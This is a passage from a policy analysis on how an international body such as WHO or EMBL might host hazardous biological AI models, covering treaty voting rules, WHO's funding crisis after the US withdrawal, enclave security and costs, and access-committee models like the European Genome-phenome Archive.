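In practice the Assembly avoids voting when it can. WHO's special procedures for the 2021 session called for decisions by consensus "as far as possible". The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, as a Mail & Guardian opinion piece by critics of WHO acknowledges. However, Slovakia had asked for a vote the day before in committee, where the text passed by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. At the same Assembly, members failed to reach consensus on a climate and health plan. Ramakrishnan reports that they then adopted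 it by 109 votes to none, with 19 abstentions, and that Germany and the United Kingdom dissociated themselves from one of its principles.

One objector cannot block WHO's members if they are willing to vote, but often they are not. The talks on the pathogen-sharing annex have already missed a deadline while negotiators look for a text that everyone can accept. Members avoid voting partly out of habit and partly because a treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so outvoting the countries where most vaccine makers are based would achieve little.

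### The argument against a host open to every state

A critic of intergovernmental hosting could argue as follows:

- Any member can block the host's rules.
- The members would include states that others suspect of running weapons programmes.
- Membership gives every country a claim to equal access.
- A host open to all states will therefore either admit the wrong users or stop working.

Two weapons treaties provide evidence on these claims. Applying their members' experience to a host for AI models is an inference, because they were not discussing such a host.

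### Twenty-five years of talks on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to check compliance. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said it could not support the approach at all. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. Richard Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) argues that the work could have continued without the consensus rule, as several delegations wanted.

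The other states could have continued negotiating, but perhaps not to much effect. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry. Majority voting would have removed the American veto, but inspectors still would not have had access to American laboratories.

In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to try again to strengthen it, after what Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention* called about 20 years of standstill. They reached this decision by consensus ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and while Russia was accusing the United States and Ukraine, without producing evidence, of running secret weapons laboratories. This suggests that consensus is sometimes possible even with hostile members. The new working group's task was to develop "specific and effective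 measures, including possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). Governments gave the group 60 days of meetings over four years.

The group has used 55 of those days. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, and its ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a procedural report. By then delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This agreement is provisional, so if one government rejects the whole report at the last session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, no government has to honour the parts it accepted. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

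CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the great majority broadly supported the draft. The United States has also held out on some points. In August it was the only delegation not to join a compromise on geography and gender in selecting scientific experts.

A consensus rule can also block routine business. Russia's objections to how observers may take part in the treaty's annual meetings have kept members from adopting rules of procedure. As of December 2025, the meetings since 2022 had done little except schedule the following year's work. A similar dispute could hold up the budget of an enclave that people use every day.

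Talks on autonomous weapons ran into the same problem in November 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook under a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Governments agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, with 2028 as the target.

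### How the chemical weapons body outvoted Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, also has nearly every country as a member, but its members can vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to seek consensus first. If they fail, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and tries again for consensus. If that fails too, two-thirds of those voting can decide.

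This mattered after chemical attacks in Syria. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW had been naming those responsible, but in late 2017 Russia vetoed the team's renewal in the UN Security Council. Other governments took the matter to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization attribute attacks itself. Its investigators concluded in April 2020 that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

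In April 2021, members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The yes votes were 85% of those cast. If abstentions had counted, the figure would have been 64%, and the motion would have failed. A host's founding agreement would need to settle whether abstentions count, because many governments prefer to abstain when a vote would anger a powerful neighbour.

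Syria remained a member and still had to admit inspectors. It was the first country to receive this penalty, according to AP (2026), and the OPCW's Executive Council lifted it in July 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Russian state agency TASS, reports that the decision passed by consensus.

The penalty does not seem to have made Assad's government more honest. It declared 26 chemical weapons locations in 2013, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. Inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets only after a new government opened the sites. But the votes did let the OPCW keep investigating and publish findings that two of its members rejected.

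Members can also limit a state's influence without suspending it. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* renews Britain's accusation that Russia has repeatedly used chemical weapons. Russia still belongs to the OPCW, but Interfax-Ukraine, citing Ukraine's foreign minister, reports that Russia has failed four times in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. In the latest election it got 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. An elected council lets members keep a distrusted government away from sensitive business without proving a charge against it.

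### Suspected programmes and equal access

Some WHO members are suspected of having biological weapons programmes. The US State Department has assessed in its arms-control compliance reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny. VECTOR, the Russian laboratory where WHO inspects smallpox stocks, was once part of the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. But governments disagree about which states have such programmes, as Russia's accusations against the United States show, and a host that excluded every accused state would lose some of its most important members.

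It is less clear how much a suspected state would gain from an enclave. The RAND report concluded that states may be able to get around access controls, and a government with its own virologists and computers could train a model at home. A state with less expertise and computing power would gain more. Any hostile government might also use its membership of the host organization to learn how the security works or what foreign scientists are studying, so members' representatives should not have access to that information.

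The claim about equal access is partly right. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. At an earlier session of the working group, Iranian institutes complained about American sanctions, and the Iranian news outlet YJC argued that Article X obliges members to help one another get full access. Exporting countries reply that they may refuse transfers that could contribute to weapons, and another article forbids helping anyone make them. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as still deeply contested in August.

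WHO's Constitution is vaguer. Its preamble says that extending the benefits of medical knowledge to all peoples is essential. A government could quote that line after a refusal but could hardly enforce it. An AI host could avoid much of the dispute by promising scientists from every member state an equal right to apply, but not a right to be admitted.

The argument's conclusion therefore does not follow for every kind of host. A universal body can keep working if its members decide by vote, and it can refuse dangerous applicants if governments do not decide individual cases. But it cannot make a government that loses a vote cooperate, and it may need that government's data, money or virus samples.

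### Decisions for governments and decisions for experts

The host's members would themselves have to make the decisions that commit their money or set how much risk everyone accepts. Other decisions would be slower and more political if governments made them. One possible division follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of model the host may hold | Member states | Their populations bear the risk |
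| Budget, admission and suspension of members | Member states | They pay, and they are judging one another |
| The hazard level of a particular model | An expert panel, using criteria that the states adopt | It takes technical knowledge |
| One researcher's request | The host's reviewers, with an appeal | Governments could trade approvals for favours |
| Emergency suspension of a user or model | The director, with a review within days | A thief could copy the weights before governments met |

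If an AI host's expert panel also had to agree unanimously, a government could block a finding through the expert it had nominated. In August 2025 the working group on biological weapons discussed what "consensus" should mean when its planned scientific advisers write reports, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). An AI host's panel could avoid this veto by deciding by majority and publishing any dissent.

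Delegates in the working group have long agreed that the experts should serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. In August 2026 they were still unsure what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, or whether the government that nominated the expert should share the blame. An AI host should settle both questions in advance, because its reviewers would see unpublished research and might have ties to the companies whose models they judge.

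### What each safeguard costs in legitimacy

Letting experts decide individual access requests is the most useful protection against a hostile member, because that member then has no vote on who gets access. But governments would have to accept refusals from people they did not choose, and the best-qualified reviewers may come mostly from a few rich countries. Regional quotas and a published record of appeals would help. Travel money would also help, since even diplomats struggle to keep up. When the working group split into parallel meetings in August to save time, some small delegations said privately that they could not follow them all.

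A qualified majority prevents one government from blocking a change to the rules, as it could under consensus. In a host with 120 members, all of them voting, it would take 41 to block a change that needed two-thirds. The outvoted countries might then not see the rules as their own. Eighty members could also loosen the safety rules against the wishes of the country that supplied most of the models, and that country might then withdraw its models. The host could require a larger majority to loosen a rule than to tighten it, though this would favour countries that already have their own models and lose little from strict rules.

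The agreement also needs to specify what happens when members cannot agree. The previous year's budget should carry over, so that a deadlock does not close the enclave. If permission to hold the riskiest models expires on a set date, its renewal should go to a vote, because under consensus a single government could shut those models down by objecting.

Suspension clauses deal with a member that has broken the rules, but they are slow. The OPCW suspended Syria three years after members voted to let the organisation attribute chemical attacks. Members may also spare a powerful ally while punishing a weaker state for the same conduct. Barring a country's scientists along with its government would punish people who had done nothing wrong. A better clause would remove the government's vote and its right to nominate researchers, but let individuals apply directly.

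Limiting membership to states that trust one another would make agreement easier, and European science organisations have long worked with smaller memberships. For biological AI, though, a small membership would defeat much of the purpose of an international host, because the countries where new viruses appear might not be members. A small group could open its enclave to users from everywhere, but non-members would have no say in the criteria for access.

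Finally, the host's secretariat could act unless its members overruled it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Diplomats often use a "silence procedure", under which a proposal also passes by default, but a single objection before the deadline blocks it. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that negotiators could not agree on using silence procedures to set up temporary groups of scientists.

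A rule that lets the secretariat act gives its staff a great deal of power, and governments may hesitate to use it against each other. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. The rule would suit decisions that are urgent and easy to reverse, such as freezing an account for two weeks, but not the release of a model's weights.

It would probably be best to have experts decide on requests, require two-thirds votes on the mandate and budget, and let a director suspend access immediately. A suspension clause is worth including for extreme cases. Membership should be restricted only as a last resort, if the countries with the most hazardous models refuse to join any wider arrangement.

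### A refused researcher and withheld samples

Suppose a member state nominates a virologist for one of its places in the enclave. She wants to use a high-risk model to study a new influenza virus spreading in her country. The host's reviewers learn that she also works for a laboratory that another member has sanctioned over chemical weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed such sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026.

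One government's sanctions should not settle the matter, so the reviewers ask the applicant what she does there. She will not say, and they refuse her. An appeal panel upholds the refusal. Her government could block the decision if it required consensus among the members, but it doesn't, so the refusal stands. Her government then announces that it will send no more virus samples to WHO's influenza network.

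Indonesia's refusal to share its viruses led to the influenza framework, so the other members would have to take the threat seriously. The invented country's bargaining power would be greatest while the virus was circulating only there. It would weaken once neighbouring countries had cases and could supply samples, or if vaccine makers could work from a published sequence.

Admitting the virologist would probably persuade the country to resume sharing samples, but every other government would learn that it could get anyone admitted by withholding a virus. Suspending the country would take too long and give it even less reason to share. The host should maintain its refusal and immediately offer to consider another nominee or have its own staff run the analysis. Both offers should stand whether or not the country resumes sharing, because otherwise the host would also be bargaining over public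 health.

If the government accepts either offer, the outbreak research can continue. If it rejects both, it may have wanted the model for something other than that research, or it may have refused out of wounded pride, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

The founding agreement could state that a refused nomination does not release a country from its duties to share samples. This rule would be easier to defend if the host were legally separate from WHO, since a government that withheld samples would be punishing one organisation for another's decision. The rule would be harder to defend if negotiators had made model access one of the benefits countries receive for their samples. The government could then say it had supplied viruses without receiving what it was owed, and the host would need to pay the agreed cash substitute quickly to answer that complaint. Even then, the government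 could withhold its samples, because the other members could outvote it but not force its laboratories to ship them.

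## WHO's money, the United States withdrawal and the cost of secure computing

A government unhappy with an international body can withhold money as well as virus samples. The United States, for years WHO's largest donor, stopped paying in 2025 and announced its departure. If WHO hosted biological AI models, it would have to pay for the secure computing enclave from its remaining funds, most of which come with conditions.

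### Dues, gifts and earmarks

Every member owes WHO yearly dues, officially called assessed contributions. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, the UN calculates each country's share mainly from the size of its economy. Nearly all of WHO's other income comes from voluntary gifts, which it sorts into three kinds: core gifts, which it can spend on anything; thematic gifts, which have light conditions; and specified gifts, which pay for a detailed project agreed with the donor.

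The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* (2026) reports that specified gifts make up 91% of voluntary contributions to WHO. Earmarked gifts provided about 78% of WHO's revenue from 2014 to 2023, according to a calculation in Devex's *Who's funding the World Health Organization*.

WHO members agreed in 2022 to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget by 2030–31. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* reports that the 20% increase approved in May 2025 should bring in another $90 million a year. That implies total dues of about $540 million a year, or roughly a quarter of the core budget, which is still far below the target. The Center for Global Development's figure of 17% is probably the share of WHO's whole income.

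Earmarking can leave an organisation short of money for salaries even when its budget looks full. By March 2025, WHO had funding for 96% of its 2024–25 core budget, but WHO (2025) reported a $317 million shortfall for salaries because most of the money was tied to particular projects. Late gifts can also cause problems, because they count as income even though WHO may have no time left in the two-year budget period to do the work they were meant for.

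An enclave would be especially exposed to both problems. A donor might pay for processors and a launch event, but the enclave would also need staff to monitor the system around the clock for years afterward. If a three-year grant ran out, WHO could not leave the machines idle until the next one, because someone would still have to guard the weights stored on them.

### A budget cut by a fifth

WHO planned a core budget of $5.3 billion for 2026 and 2027, but members approved $4.2 billion. WHO raises money separately for emergencies and polio, on which it spends about $2 billion more. When members approved the core budget, it was $1.7 billion short of funding. By May 2026 that gap had shrunk to $420 million, or 10%, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The EU's *WHA79* statement that month put the gap at 15%, possibly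 using an older count, since UN News (2026) had reported in February that WHO had raised about 85%.

Emergency work was worse off, with a funding gap of $553 million. WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the first days of an outbreak response, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million.

WHO has also been spending more than it receives, with expenses of $3.4 billion and revenue of $3.1 billion in 2025. Its expenses exceeded its revenue in 2024 too, and WHO's *Audited financial statements 2024 (A78/18)* (2025) explains that the organisation was using contributions from earlier years. That is a normal way to spend a multi-year contribution, but WHO can't do this for long when new contributions are shrinking.

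By 13 March 2026, 2,507 people had left WHO's staff, including 1,232 whose posts WHO had abolished. Sassmannshausen reports that the workforce was 9.4% smaller by December 2025 and would be nearly a quarter smaller by mid-2026. The Center for Global Development finds that the deepest cuts fell on headquarters, where an enclave's rule-writers and lawyers would probably work. Raul Thomas, an assistant director-general, told the Assembly that people still expect the same results from fewer staff.

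### The largest donor leaves

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO. The United States considers that it left on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services fact sheet *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2026). The government blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence. The United States ended all funding to WHO and recalled its personnel. WHO replied that the decision made both the United States and the world less safe.

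HHS (2026) puts recent United States payments to WHO at about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. Together these come to about $681 million, more than a fifth of WHO's 2024 revenue.

WHO does not accept that the United States has left. When the country joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided that it paid what it owed for the current financial year, which it has not done. Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) reported the debt in January, and by May the Assembly put the unpaid amount for 2024 and 2025 at about $280 million. A State Department official quoted by RNZ (2026) disputed that the law requires payment before departure.

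In May 2026 the Assembly agreed to suspend the United States' voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remains unpaid. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026) quotes WHO's former legal counsel, Gian Luca Burci, as saying that WHO still regards the United States as a member. The debt on WHO's books therefore keeps growing, though nobody expects the United States to pay soon.

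Argentina has also tried to leave. The UN received its notice on 17 March 2025, and the withdrawal was to take effect a year later. But WHO's Constitution has no exit clause, and Argentina has no reservation like the American one. According to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), WHO's Director-General advised members not to accept the withdrawal as effective. The Assembly noted the letter and decided that no further action was desirable "at this stage", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

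Seven Soviet-bloc countries announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving WHO. WHO listed them as inactive members and let them return a few years later for a fraction of their unpaid dues. This precedent makes it easier for a country to come back, but it also lets governments stop paying for years at a modest price, which is a problem for a service that needs money every month.

Other members also fall behind on their dues. WHO collects only about 70% of the total, and $184 million for 2025 was unpaid. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* attributes three-quarters of that to the United States and the rest to 46 other countries.

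### American developers without an American member

Besides the loss of money, the United States withdrawal is a problem for a WHO enclave because many leading AI developers are American, and their government no longer takes part in WHO. The withdrawal order also said that the United States would not be bound by the Pandemic Agreement or the revised International Health Regulations and would stay out of WHO negotiations, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026).

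WHO could still sign contracts with the companies, as it does with influenza vaccine makers. An American developer could promise to deposit a model's weights in an enclave in Geneva. But the US government could forbid the export, and WHO would have no treaty to invoke and no American delegate to persuade. If the developer broke its promise, WHO could go to arbitration, but no shared rules would let it ask the developer's regulator to step in.

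The United States would also have reason to complain, because an international host would set conditions for models built under American law without the American government having a vote on them. Even if the United States is legally still a member, as Burci argues, it would have little influence while it stayed away and couldn't vote.

Some technical cooperation has continued since the withdrawal. The CDC admitted WHO's smallpox inspectors, and the United States remains in the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which also serves as WHO's office for the Americas but has its own budget and decision-making. In November 2026, *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026) described PAHO's review of measles evidence from the CDC. PAHO might therefore be a way to reach American health officials about an enclave. It would be of limited use, since its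 members come only from the Americas and health officials do not control the export of AI models.

### How thieves could get the weights

A secure enclave needs processors, but much of the difficulty is in keeping the model weights inside it. The host would store the weights encrypted and decrypt them only on isolated machines. Two people would have to approve any access to the files, so that no single administrator could copy them. The host would also have to check new hardware and software before installing them, since an attacker might tamper with either before delivery.

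It can also limit how much data leaves. A model with 40 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 80 gigabytes. If the enclave releases at most 100 megabytes of results a day, smuggling the model out in those results would take 800 days, and someone should notice before then.

That protection is weaker than it looks, because a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and cut the time to 200 days. If the hosted model is a retrained version of an open one, such as Evo 2, the thief already has most of it and needs only the changes. Developers can often store those in a few hundred megabytes, so the theft might take three days. The host would then depend on its output reviewers to notice that a file of "results" was really part of a model.

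A foreign intelligence service could also recruit or threaten an insider. National laboratories deal with this partly through security clearances, but WHO has no clearance system and hires from countries that distrust one another. If one government vetted the staff, others would object, and if each government vetted its own citizens, a hostile member could approve its own spy. Splitting sensitive tasks between people of different nationalities would help a little but would require more staff.

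An enclave run this way could probably keep out ordinary criminals, but it would be unwise to promise protection against a determined state.

### What a small enclave might cost

The following estimate is for an enclave with 60 active users who run and retrain existing models. The enclave could not train a large model from scratch. The prices are illustrative assumptions, not supplier quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
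|---|---|---|
| Processors | 64 at $40,000 each, including servers and networking; replaced every four years | $640,000 |
| Electricity | 1.5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, all year at $0.25 per kilowatt-hour | $210,000 |
| Secure rooms, storage and backups | Rented space in an existing building | $400,000 |
| Round-the-clock watch | Two posts, ten people | $1,800,000 |
| Output reviewers | Six people | $1,080,000 |
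| Engineers, user checks, legal work and management | Six people | $1,080,000 |
| Outside security tests and audits | Fixed sum | $500,000 |
| WHO's charge for overheads | 13% of everything above | $740,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $6.5 million** |

Each employee costs $180,000 a year. A post staffed day and night needs about five people, because a week has 168 hours and one person works about 34 of them after holidays, illness and training. The number of reviewers is based on each user asking to take out two results a week and each result taking 90 minutes to check, for a total of 180 hours a week.

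Staff account for about 60% of the total cost and processors for only a tenth. If processors cost twice as much, the total would rise by about $0.7 million. If users took out twice as many results, the extra reviewers would add $1.2 million. A host that wanted to save money would therefore do better to limit the number of outputs that need human review than to look for cheaper processors. Serious protection against state attackers would cost more. Doubling the staff would bring the total to about $11 million and might still not be enough.

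The BioHub laboratory costs about CHF 650,000 a year, or roughly $0.8 million at an assumed $1.25 to the franc. The enclave would cost about eight times as much. Neither figure includes construction of a building.

WHO could afford $6.5 million, which is about 0.3% of its annual core budget. But the money would have to come from flexible funds, which plenty of other work also needs. One year of the enclave would cost about a third of what the emergency contingency fund held in May 2026, and a health minister could reasonably prefer to spend that money on the next Ebola outbreak.

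A yearly charge on commercial developers, like the $28 million a year that influenza companies contribute, would avoid that contest. A charge of that size would be more than four times the estimate.

### WHO's own computers

WHO has run digital systems for years, but they have given it little practice at guarding dangerous biological AI. Its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence opened in Berlin in 2021 with German support. The Hub works on EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources), a system that searches news reports and other public sources for early signs of outbreaks. Because this source material is already published, stealing it would not expose any secrets.

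Much of the Hub's other work is training and advice. In a November 2025 newsletter, the WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence (2025) described two years of help for outbreak-monitoring teams in Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Djibouti. It also announced a report on what makes a platform for sharing pathogen genomes trustworthy. This experience would help WHO write an enclave's rules, and the Hub's contacts with public health institutes could help it find users, but running the enclave's computers is a different kind of work.

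The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) in Geneva comes closer to that job. It has provided computing to UN bodies since 1971 and now sells them cloud hosting and cybersecurity. It has no legal personality and relies on WHO's, so WHO could probably use it without creating a new organisation. UNICC can keep an agency's payroll and email running, but hazardous model weights would be a more tempting target for attackers, and it would need to hire or borrow people who understand biology.

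Two breaches give some reason for caution. In April 2020, WHO announced that about 450 active email addresses and passwords belonging to its staff had leaked online. It said the leak did not put its current systems at risk but did affect an older one, which staff, retirees and partners used. In 2019, hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna. The UN did not tell most of its staff, who learned of the breach when The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, reported it in January 2020.

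Neither case involved an enclave, and large companies and governments have suffered worse breaches. The silence after the second breach is more worrying, because governments and DNA-synthesis companies would need to know within hours if hazardous weights leaked.

### Contractors and immunity

WHO would probably hire someone else to operate the machines. Using a national computing centre, as WHO uses Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory for the BioHub, would take much of the cost off WHO's budget but leave users dependent on the host state.

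A cloud company could supply processors quickly and already has staff on duty at night. But the largest ones are American, and US law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. Confidential computing would make it harder for the company to read the weights, but a court could still order it to close the account. The company could also close the account over an unpaid bill, which is a risk given WHO's finances.

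WHO's legal immunities would help with some of this. Under a 1947 UN convention on specialised agencies, WHO's property and archives are immune from search and seizure in countries that have accepted the convention, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. Courts there can't hear a case against WHO unless it waives its immunity. If WHO owned the copy of the weights in a Swiss enclave, a Swiss court could not simply order the copy seized. The BioHub's users have less protection because the laboratory in Spiez belongs to Switzerland.

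Working for WHO does not make a contractor immune, so a court could still order a cloud company to stop providing the service, and the police could arrest one of its engineers. The United States has not joined the convention, so WHO's immunity there rests on American legislation and a presidential order, which a president can revoke. An enclave in the United States would therefore have the least protection from its host government, which is also the government most likely to want control over it.

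Immunity also protects WHO from people with good reason to sue it. Suppose a contractor's mistake lets someone copy a developer's weights. Neither the developer nor a country that later suffered an attack could sue WHO in an ordinary court. National data-protection and security regulators could not inspect the enclave without WHO's permission, and breach-reporting laws might not apply to it.

Developers would be foolish to deposit valuable weights on those terms. The 1947 convention does require agencies to provide a way to settle contract disputes, and WHO's influenza contracts already allow for arbitration. An enclave's founding agreement could go further by admitting outside inspectors, requiring breaches to be reported within a day, and waiving immunity for claims up to a fixed sum. WHO would then need insurance or a reserve to pay such claims, and the $6.5 million includes neither.

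## The European Molecular Biology Laboratory and other hosts outside WHO

WHO is short of money, and the US government no longer takes part in its work. Governments could ask another body to run an enclave instead, and that body could take one of three legal forms. A universal agency, such as WHO, is founded by treaty and open to almost every state. A limited-membership science organisation is also founded by treaty, but only some states can join, and they share the cost of facilities they all use. A public-private coalition is a private organisation, registered under one country's law, whose board spends money from governments, charities and sometimes companies.

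The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) is a limited-membership organisation that runs some of the world's largest biological databases. It has announced no plan to guard hazardous AI models, so any lesson from it about hosting them is an inference. CEPI, the coalition that funds vaccine development, is planning an AI platform.

### Who owns EMBL and who pays

Portugal's science funding agency, FCT, says that prominent scientists wanted EMBL to restore balance in molecular biology, which the United States then dominated. Governments signed its founding treaty in 1973. EMBL now has 29 member states, all European except Israel, and Australia is an associate member. EMBL's *Annual Report* (2026) puts its income for 2025 at €373.6 million, with 44% coming from member states' regular contributions. Much of the rest came from research grants, donations and fees.

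Each member pays according to its national income but has one vote on EMBL's Council. Under the *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), a simple majority settles most questions, but the budget needs two-thirds of the members voting. The countries in favour must also pay at least two-thirds of all contributions, unless only one country votes no. In 2025 Germany paid 20.6%, the United Kingdom 14.6% and France 13.8%. Germany and either of the other two could therefore block a budget together, but no country could do so alone. WHO's largest contributors have no such protection, which may be one reason they prefer earmarked gifts to higher dues.

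EMBL can also plan further ahead than WHO. Its Council sets a minimum period for which every member must take part in the current programme, and a government that wants to leave must stay until that period ends. The present programme began in 2022 and the next starts in 2027. The small enclave estimated earlier at $6.5 million a year would cost about 1.5% of EMBL's income, assuming $1.15 to the euro. The United Kingdom alone gave EMBL an extra €10.9 million in 2025 for data infrastructure.

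The drawback is that only countries belonging to a related body, the European Molecular Biology Conference, can join the treaty. Others may become associate members, which can use all of EMBL's programmes and services but, according to EMBL's *Member states*, can only observe Council meetings and have no vote. Australia, an associate member, paid €4.1 million in 2025, more than 19 of the 29 full members. Argentina used to be an associate member too. A government in Africa or South America could pay for its scientists to have a place at EMBL this way, but it would have no vote on the rules.

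### Open data by treaty and by habit

EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), near Cambridge in England, runs most of the laboratory's data services. Almost all of these services are open to anybody, and together they receive 122 million web requests on an average day. One of them, the European Nucleotide Archive, is among three linked collections whose operators told WHO's negotiators that they did not want to police their users.

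EMBL's treaty requires that the results of the laboratory's work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". This duty covers what EMBL itself produces, so EMBL-EBI could probably store another developer's model under restrictions. It would have a weaker case for keeping a new version secret if its own scientists had retrained the model. All 29 governments would have to agree to change the treaty.

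EMBL-EBI already works closely with an AI developer, Google DeepMind. It manages a public database of the protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* lists more than 260 million structures, and Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports over 3.4 million users in 190 countries.

Hosting predictions is much easier than hosting a model. EMBL-EBI publishes predictions that AlphaFold has already made, so it doesn't need to keep the database secret or judge what users want it for. It does check the predictions for accuracy. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a team at EMBL-EBI tested ways to tell which predictions of joined proteins were reliable. An enclave's reviewers would have to judge whether a result was dangerous, and an accurate prediction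 may be more dangerous than a poor one.

The partners' latest large release concerns viruses. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used AlphaFold on the full protein sets of 2,812 viruses from 23 families that matter to human health. They were confident in the predicted structures of 8,028 protein pairs. They grouped similar contact surfaces into 1,598 types, of which 471 resembled none found by experiment. The results include proteins that vaccine designers study and enzymes that antiviral drugs could block.

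EMBL-EBI put the whole set online in September 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia y Google DeepMind usan IA para mapear las proteínas* (2026) reports that the licence allows academic and commercial use, and that NVIDIA also released the prediction tool, so other teams can run it on new viruses. A laboratory in a poor country can start work at once, without applying for access.

Knowing a protein's shape is not enough to work out how to make a virus spread faster, and the case for publishing these structures is strong. But if predictions count as data, the release might belong at BDL-1, the level at which Bloomfield and colleagues would place users under managed access. EMBL-EBI would have to change its way of thinking to run an enclave, and some of its staff and users would probably object.

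### How an archive can store data without choosing its users

EMBL-EBI has one large service that restricts access, the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA). It opened the archive in 2008 for genetic and medical data that could identify the people they came from, and now runs it with the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona. The archive stores the data, but separate data-access committees decide who may use them.

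Suppose a hospital has sequenced the genomes of 2,000 cancer patients. It first signs EGA's *Data Processing Agreement*, under which the hospital is the "data controller" and decides what the data are for, while EMBL and the Barcelona centre only process them on its behalf. The hospital then appoints a committee of one or more people and writes an access agreement that sets out how users must store the data and what they may do with them. The hospital uploads the files, and the archive publishes a description that anybody can search.

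A scientist elsewhere finds the description and applies through the archive's website. According to EGA's *About*, she has to justify her request and sign the access agreement. Her application goes to the hospital's committee, which compares her project with what the patients consented to. The archive's staff take no part in the decision. If the committee approves, it grants access through an online portal and she can download the files.

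EGA's *What is a DAC?* asks committees to answer first enquiries within two weeks where they can. Some never answer, in which case the archive tries to find a responsive person at the institution. If it can't, it withdraws the dataset and deletes the files from its system. The archive doesn't decide who gets access, but it keeps some emergency powers. After a suspected breach, it can cut off an account, withdraw the data or disconnect the system.

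This arrangement spares EMBL-EBI from judging thousands of projects, and it lets a hospital use a foreign archive without giving up control of its data. Countries can also keep the files within their borders. Finland, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden launched a federated version in 2022, with a storage site in each country, and more than 20 other sites were preparing to join. Under Federated EGA Norway's *Submitter Organisation Data Access Policy for Genomic datasets*, each institution that deposits data appoints its own committee.

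### Should a developer approve the users of its own model?

If an enclave adopted the archive's access rules, a company could deposit a hazardous model and appoint the committee that approves its users. The company knows its model well and might trust a host that could not give anyone access without the company's consent. Developers who would refuse to give control to an international body might accept those terms.

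However, the archive's committees protect patients, and the hospital that deals with those patients is a sensible judge of their wishes. If someone misuses a biological AI model, the victims could be anywhere, and most will never have dealt with the developer. The developer may also want to refuse a competitor, or a scientist who has criticised its product.

A committee's terms can also reflect the depositor's situation. *Policy for processing data access requests*, from University Health Network, a hospital group in Toronto, limits applicants to academic, non-profit and government researchers. That may suit data from patients who agreed to non-commercial research, but the same rule for a hazardous model would exclude the vaccine companies that might need it most.

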